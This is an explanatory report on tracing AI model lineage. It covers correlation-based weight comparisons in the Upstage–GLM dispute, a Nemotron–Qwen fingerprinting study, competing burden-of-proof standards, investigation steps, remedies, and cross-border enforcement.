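Normalization weights usually start at 1, and most stay positive and close together during training. Two lists of such numbers point in almost the same direction, so their cosine similarity is high even if they have no detailed pattern in common. Subtracting each list's average first leaves only the pattern. The cosine similarity of what remains is the Pearson correlation:

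r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / (√Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × √Σ (bᵢ − b̄)²)

Here ā and b̄ are the averages of a and b. For example, if a = (1.1, 0.9, 1, 1) and b = (1, 1, 1.1, 0.9), their plain cosine similarity is 4/4.02, or about 0.995. Both lists have an average of 1, and subtracting it gives (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0.1, −0.1), so their correlation is exactly 0.

If both lists have average μ and standard deviation σ, the two measures are related by

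cos = (μ² + rσ²) / (μ² + σ²)

With r = 0, the cosine is 0.99 when the standard deviation is 10 percent of the average, and 0.968 when it is 18 percent. Two uncorrelated lists of numbers could therefore produce Ko's score if they stay fairly close to their averages. The tables in the attention and feed-forward layers don't have this problem, because their weights are centered on zero, so subtracting the average changes little.

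Cho Kyunghyun, a computer scientist at New York University, recommended the centered measure during the dispute. Ko's company, Sionic AI, later used it in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and conceded there that the shared average can inflate cosine similarity and that a score of 0.99 means little without a baseline from other pairs of models. The centered correlation with GLM was about 0.01 for Solar, 0.02 for Phi, and 1.0 for INTELLECT-3, which the American company Prime Intellect built from GLM-4.5-Air.

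The INTELLECT-3 result shows that the centered measure can detect a real descendant of GLM. Without it, Solar's low score might have meant only that the measure never detects anything. For a layer with 4,096 weights, chance typically produces correlations of up to about 0.016 in either direction, so a correlation of 0.01 is to be expected from unrelated models.

A low correlation between two models' normalization weights doesn't by itself rule out that one was derived from the other. Someone who reordered the numbers that pass between layers would have to reorder the normalization weights too, and the correlation would disappear. Upstage's training records make such reordering unlikely, but those records came from the company itself.

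In *업스테이지 ‘중국 AI 모델 복사’ 주장에 “검증하겠다”*, 심 describes other checks suggested by Im Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University. He would compare the variance of the weights and the absolute differences between them, and look for outliers in the same positions. Unusually large weights that match position by position are harder to explain by a common starting value.

### The Nemotron and Qwen study

Even a well-chosen measure may reveal more about a model's family than about its parent. In August 2026 Chang and colleagues tested how detectable a model's ancestry remains after another company retrains and renames the model. They used NVIDIA's Nemotron models because NVIDIA documents whether each one started from Qwen, Llama or NVIDIA's own weights.

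The comparison used two methods. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compared the weights, using only its combined score for the five weight features and ignoring architecture and vocabulary. VAIL ran each model on a fixed set of tokens and recorded the scores it gave to possible next tokens. VAIL then uses these scores to compute a linear approximation of the model, a table M that turns inputs into scores. The fingerprint is the list of sizes |λ₁|, |λ₂|, … of M's eigenvalues, the factors by which M stretches inputs whose direction it doesn't change. Comparing two models' lists gives a similarity between 0 and 1. VAIL calls this a behavioral fingerprint, but it requires the next-token scores, which endpoints rarely return in full.

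For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues found the most similar models in a catalog and counted how many were Qwen models. They divided Qwen's share of these neighbors by its share of the whole catalog. A result of 1 would mean that Qwen models are as common among the neighbors as in the catalog. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Cisco's catalog | VAIL's catalog |
|---|---|---|
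| Models in the catalog | 184 | 1,159 |
| Neighbors counted for each model | 15 | 100 |
| Nemotron models built on Qwen weights | 22 | 27 |
| Qwen's share of the catalog | 12.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen's share of their neighbors | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Enrichment | 1.74 times (1.46–2.02) | 1.89 times (1.53–2.24) |
| Qwen's share for Nemotrons built on NVIDIA weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Qwen's share for Nemotrons built on Llama weights | 0.0% | 3.9% |

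Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from NVIDIA's documents. To see whether chance could explain this, Chang and colleagues randomly reassigned the models to the groups 100,000 times. In Cisco's catalog, none of the random assignments fit the expected order as well as the real one, and in VAIL's only one did. They also checked Google and Meta models, which have no documented Qwen parents. Neither family had significantly more Qwen neighbors than expected from the catalogs.

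These group averages are a poor guide to a single model. In Cisco's catalog, Nemotrons built on Qwen weights had, on average, about three Qwen models among their 15 nearest neighbors, when two would be expected by chance. But the share of Qwen neighbors for individual models ranged from 7 to 33 percent both for these Nemotrons and for those built on NVIDIA's own weights, so a Nemotron of unknown ancestry with a share of 20 percent could belong to either group. The averages may also understate the connection, because some neighbors that didn't count as Qwen may be other Nemotrons built on Qwen weights.

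The result is weaker for the Nemotron family as a whole. Enrichment was 1.46-fold in VAIL's catalog but 1.27-fold in Cisco's, where the interval of 0.99 to 1.56 includes 1, or no enrichment. All the intervals are probably too narrow, because several of the models are versions from one series but were counted as separate evidence.

The methods give different results for the Nemotrons built on NVIDIA's own weights. Qwen's share of their neighbors was average in Cisco's catalog but 1.37 times the average in VAIL's. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to write training data, so the Nemotrons' answers may resemble Qwen's even though their weights don't. Differences between the catalogs or the methods could also explain the gap, and the study can't distinguish these possibilities.

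The study therefore supports the ancestry NVIDIA had already disclosed but doesn't independently prove which model came from which. It also doesn't establish where the training data came from, whether Alibaba can still access or update any of the models, or whether a particular flaw passed from Qwen to Nemotron. In its post on the study, Cisco describes fingerprints as evidence for further inquiry.

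### Who has to prove it

In its Model Provenance Constitution, Cisco accepts three kinds of evidence that one model derives from another:

- official documentation in which the developer names the parent model and the method
- verification of the checkpoints, by matching hashes, comparing them layer by layer, or rerunning the script that produced one from the other
- outside analysis that is peer-reviewed or widely cited

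When the evidence is ambiguous, reviewers should label the two models independent. Cisco argues that a false match immediately leads to a licensing accusation, an ownership claim or a security alert, while later audits and manual reviews can catch a missed match. The Upstage dispute supports the first half of that argument, because one badly chosen measure forced a company with a clean record to open its training logs to the public within a day.

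The second half holds only where somebody does those audits, which is unlikely for most of the models on Hugging Face. The standard also leaves unclear when similarity counts as proof. A layer-by-layer comparison can establish derivation, but Chang and colleagues write that statistical similarity between weights isn't enough on its own, and Cisco's summary doesn't explain when it becomes enough. "Widely cited" is also a poor test, because a mistaken accusation can attract many citations.

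South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT instead put the burden of proof on the developer, as it did when it eliminated Naver Cloud for using a borrowed encoder. Teams then had ten days to object to the result.

This approach makes sense partly because a developer already has its logs and checkpoints, while an outsider would have to reconstruct what happened from the finished weights. The teams were also asking for public support. Lee Seong-yeop of Korea University, quoted in Weekly Kyunghyang's *‘기술 자립’서 뒤집힌 경쟁판…소버린 AI, 2차전 관건은*, called freedom from technological dependence the minimum requirement. Dong-Ilbo's *네이버 탈락시킨 ‘프롬 스크래치’ 잣대* (2026) compares the policy with arms production, where one American screw in a Korean weapon can mean Korea needs American permission to export it.

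Cho disagreed with how the ministry had applied its standard. He regretted Naver's disqualification because he thinks a model's intelligence lies in how well it combines text, images and sound. He also opposed making the criteria stricter and more detailed. A further, practical objection is that an honest developer that has lost its early checkpoints would fail, while a dishonest one might pass with forged records.

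The right burden depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose p is the probability that one model derives from another, F is the harm from acting on a false match, and M is the harm from ignoring a real one. Acting does less harm on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

The same evidence can justify testing a model but not accusing its developer of theft. If a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as a missed copy, an accusation is justified only if the probability that the model is a copy is above 0.9. If a hospital model might have inherited a dangerous fault and the only action is to test it, missing a copy may do nine times as much harm as testing the model unnecessarily, and a probability above 0.1 is enough.

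This favors Cisco's standard for penalties and public accusations, and the ministry's for subsidies, certificates and government contracts. In the Pangu dispute, for example, HonestAGI's curves would not have justified a penalty against Huawei. But a government about to fund the model as an independent one could reasonably have asked Huawei for the training records.

### An order of inquiry

Investigators should start with the checks that take little effort and harm nobody. Before contacting anyone, they should save and date the suspect files, their hashes, and any pages or answers they rely on, because repositories and endpoints can disappear within days.

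Investigators should then look for a declared alias. Model pages, license notices, registry filings and release documents may already name the parent, as NVIDIA's do for Nemotron. If the developer has disclosed the connection, investigators only need to check that the disclosure is accurate and appears in the registry.

The investigator next compares hashes, first of whole files and then of individual tensors. If the hashes differ, the investigator can compare fingerprints, but the score has to be judged against a background distribution. This requires scoring the alleged parent against many unrelated models with the same dimensions, and against at least one documented descendant. If k of N unrelated models score as high as the suspect, (k + 1)/(N + 1) is a cautious estimate of how often an unrelated model would do so. Ko could have made a small version of this comparison with Llama and Phi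 before posting anything.

The investigator should choose the measure and the threshold before seeing the scores. A model has hundreds of tables, and someone who compares one after another will eventually find a pair that looks alike. A table that looks suspicious only after the scores are seen needs a fresh test with another measure.

Published error rates can't replace a background distribution. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that 98.1 percent of the matches found by Cisco's kit were correct and that it found 94.6 percent of the related pairs. Half of the test pairs were related. If only one suspect in 1,000 were related, only about 5 percent of the matches would be correct at the same error rates. That estimate rests on the one false match implied by the 98.1 percent figure, although Cisco's description of the errors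 suggests there were none.

A hosted product needs an extra check, because the operator may change the model during the investigation. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system from VAIL that regularly sends an endpoint the same prompts and compares the new answers X with earlier answers Y. For each prompt it calculates the energy distance

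D = 2 × (average distance between X and Y) − (average distance within X) − (average distance within Y)

The system adds up the results for all prompts and tests the total by random reshuffling. In controlled tests, it detected changes in model family, version, quantization and serving software. Leshin and colleagues also found substantial differences between companies hosting the same model, including in how stable their services were. An investigator should therefore confirm that an endpoint is stable before comparing it with another.

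A strong match justifies a request for records. Cisco suggests that buyers ask vendors about base checkpoints, derivation methods, major datasets, distillation teachers, reward models (which score a model's answers during training), licenses, and who has access after release. In a dispute about copied weights, the company may need to hand over only the random seed, a few checkpoints, and the data used between them.

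The developer should also see the accusation before the public does, along with the code and the scores for unrelated models behind it. Someone at Upstage could have pointed out the problem with normalization weights in a private email. A hearing may turn up an innocent explanation that no fingerprint would reveal, such as a license the owner granted privately. The hearing needs a deadline that is clear from the start, so that the developer can't delay indefinitely. If a fault could hurt people in the meantime, the authority can suspend the product first and hear the developer immediately afterwards.

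The written decision should state the exact relationship, the versions tested and, if the evidence shows it, which model was derived from the other. It should also list the evidence on both sides and explain how the developer can appeal. If the evidence is inconclusive, it is better to record "unresolved" than "independent", because a later investigator may read "independent" as proof that the models are unrelated.

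### Remedies that fit the facts

Different findings justify different actions:

| Finding | Suitable action |
|---|---|
| Two entries run on the same weights, and the company disclosed this | Link the entries and count the weights once |
| The company gave a false name or origin | Correct the entry and notify customers; penalize the company if the law required disclosure |
| The weights derive from a licensed model | Require credit, payment or removal, as the license provides |
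| The weights derive from a banned model | Extend the ban to every alias and derivative that its wording covers |
| The model trained only on another model's outputs | Apply only rules that cover distillation or synthetic data |
| The evidence is inconclusive | Leave the entries separate, record the open question and test again when new evidence appears |

Linking entries is the mildest remedy and often the most useful, because a later recall can then reach every product. The registrar can link entries even if no one has broken a rule. The registrar should keep the link reversible and, if the link turns out to be wrong, tell everyone who received the information.

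To enforce a license, an owner must show that the other company's model descends from its own, that the license covers this use, that the company accepted the license or had to follow it, and that the company broke its terms. A company can often fix a missing credit with one line on a product page or by naming the original model in a technical report, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5.

A ban is harder to apply to a model with aliases because the authority has to find them first. Splunk's *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility* advises organizations to list each model's source repository and known parent models, where it runs, and which tasks it supports. With this inventory, an agency could search for a banned model's hash or fingerprint and find a renamed copy. Each supplier should have its own chance to respond.

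### Acting across borders

Existing laws mostly allow a government to act on products in its own market, wherever the weights came from. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign providers that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, and officials can request their technical files. Once the high-risk rules take effect, foreign providers of high-risk systems will also need a representative in the EU whom officials can contact. New York can fine a large developer that operates in the state for making a false statement, even if its headquarters are elsewhere. China can act against an application used by its public if the application misstates which filed model it runs on.

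Getting evidence from abroad is harder. A regulator can refuse or suspend a product at home, but it generally can't compel a foreign company with no local presence to hand over its weights. It may have to ask the local importer, customer or hosting company instead, and they may not have the training records. The South Korean ministry avoided this difficulty by making proof of independence a condition of support.

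Governments have more freedom when they are the customer. The American order against DeepSeek products binds the agencies that use them, so it doesn't depend on jurisdiction over DeepSeek. Splunk reports that a US defense law bars DeepSeek models from intelligence systems. Any agency can write a contract that requires a vendor to disclose parent models, permit testing, and pay for a replacement if the disclosure is false. It can enforce that contract against a domestic vendor even if the developer of the original weights is overseas.

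License owners have to rely on courts. Copyright may not protect weights in every country, since a training program, not a person, sets the numbers. A contract is easier to enforce against a company that accepted it, but a business that bought a renamed copy from someone else may never have seen the terms. An owner who wins in one country may still need a court in another to recognize the judgment before it takes effect there.

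A registry's finding doesn't automatically bind foreign registries either. If Korea decided that two entries had the same weights, EU officials would still have to apply the AI Act's own definitions to those products. If Korea shared the hashes, fingerprints, test code and background scores, they could repeat the comparison themselves.
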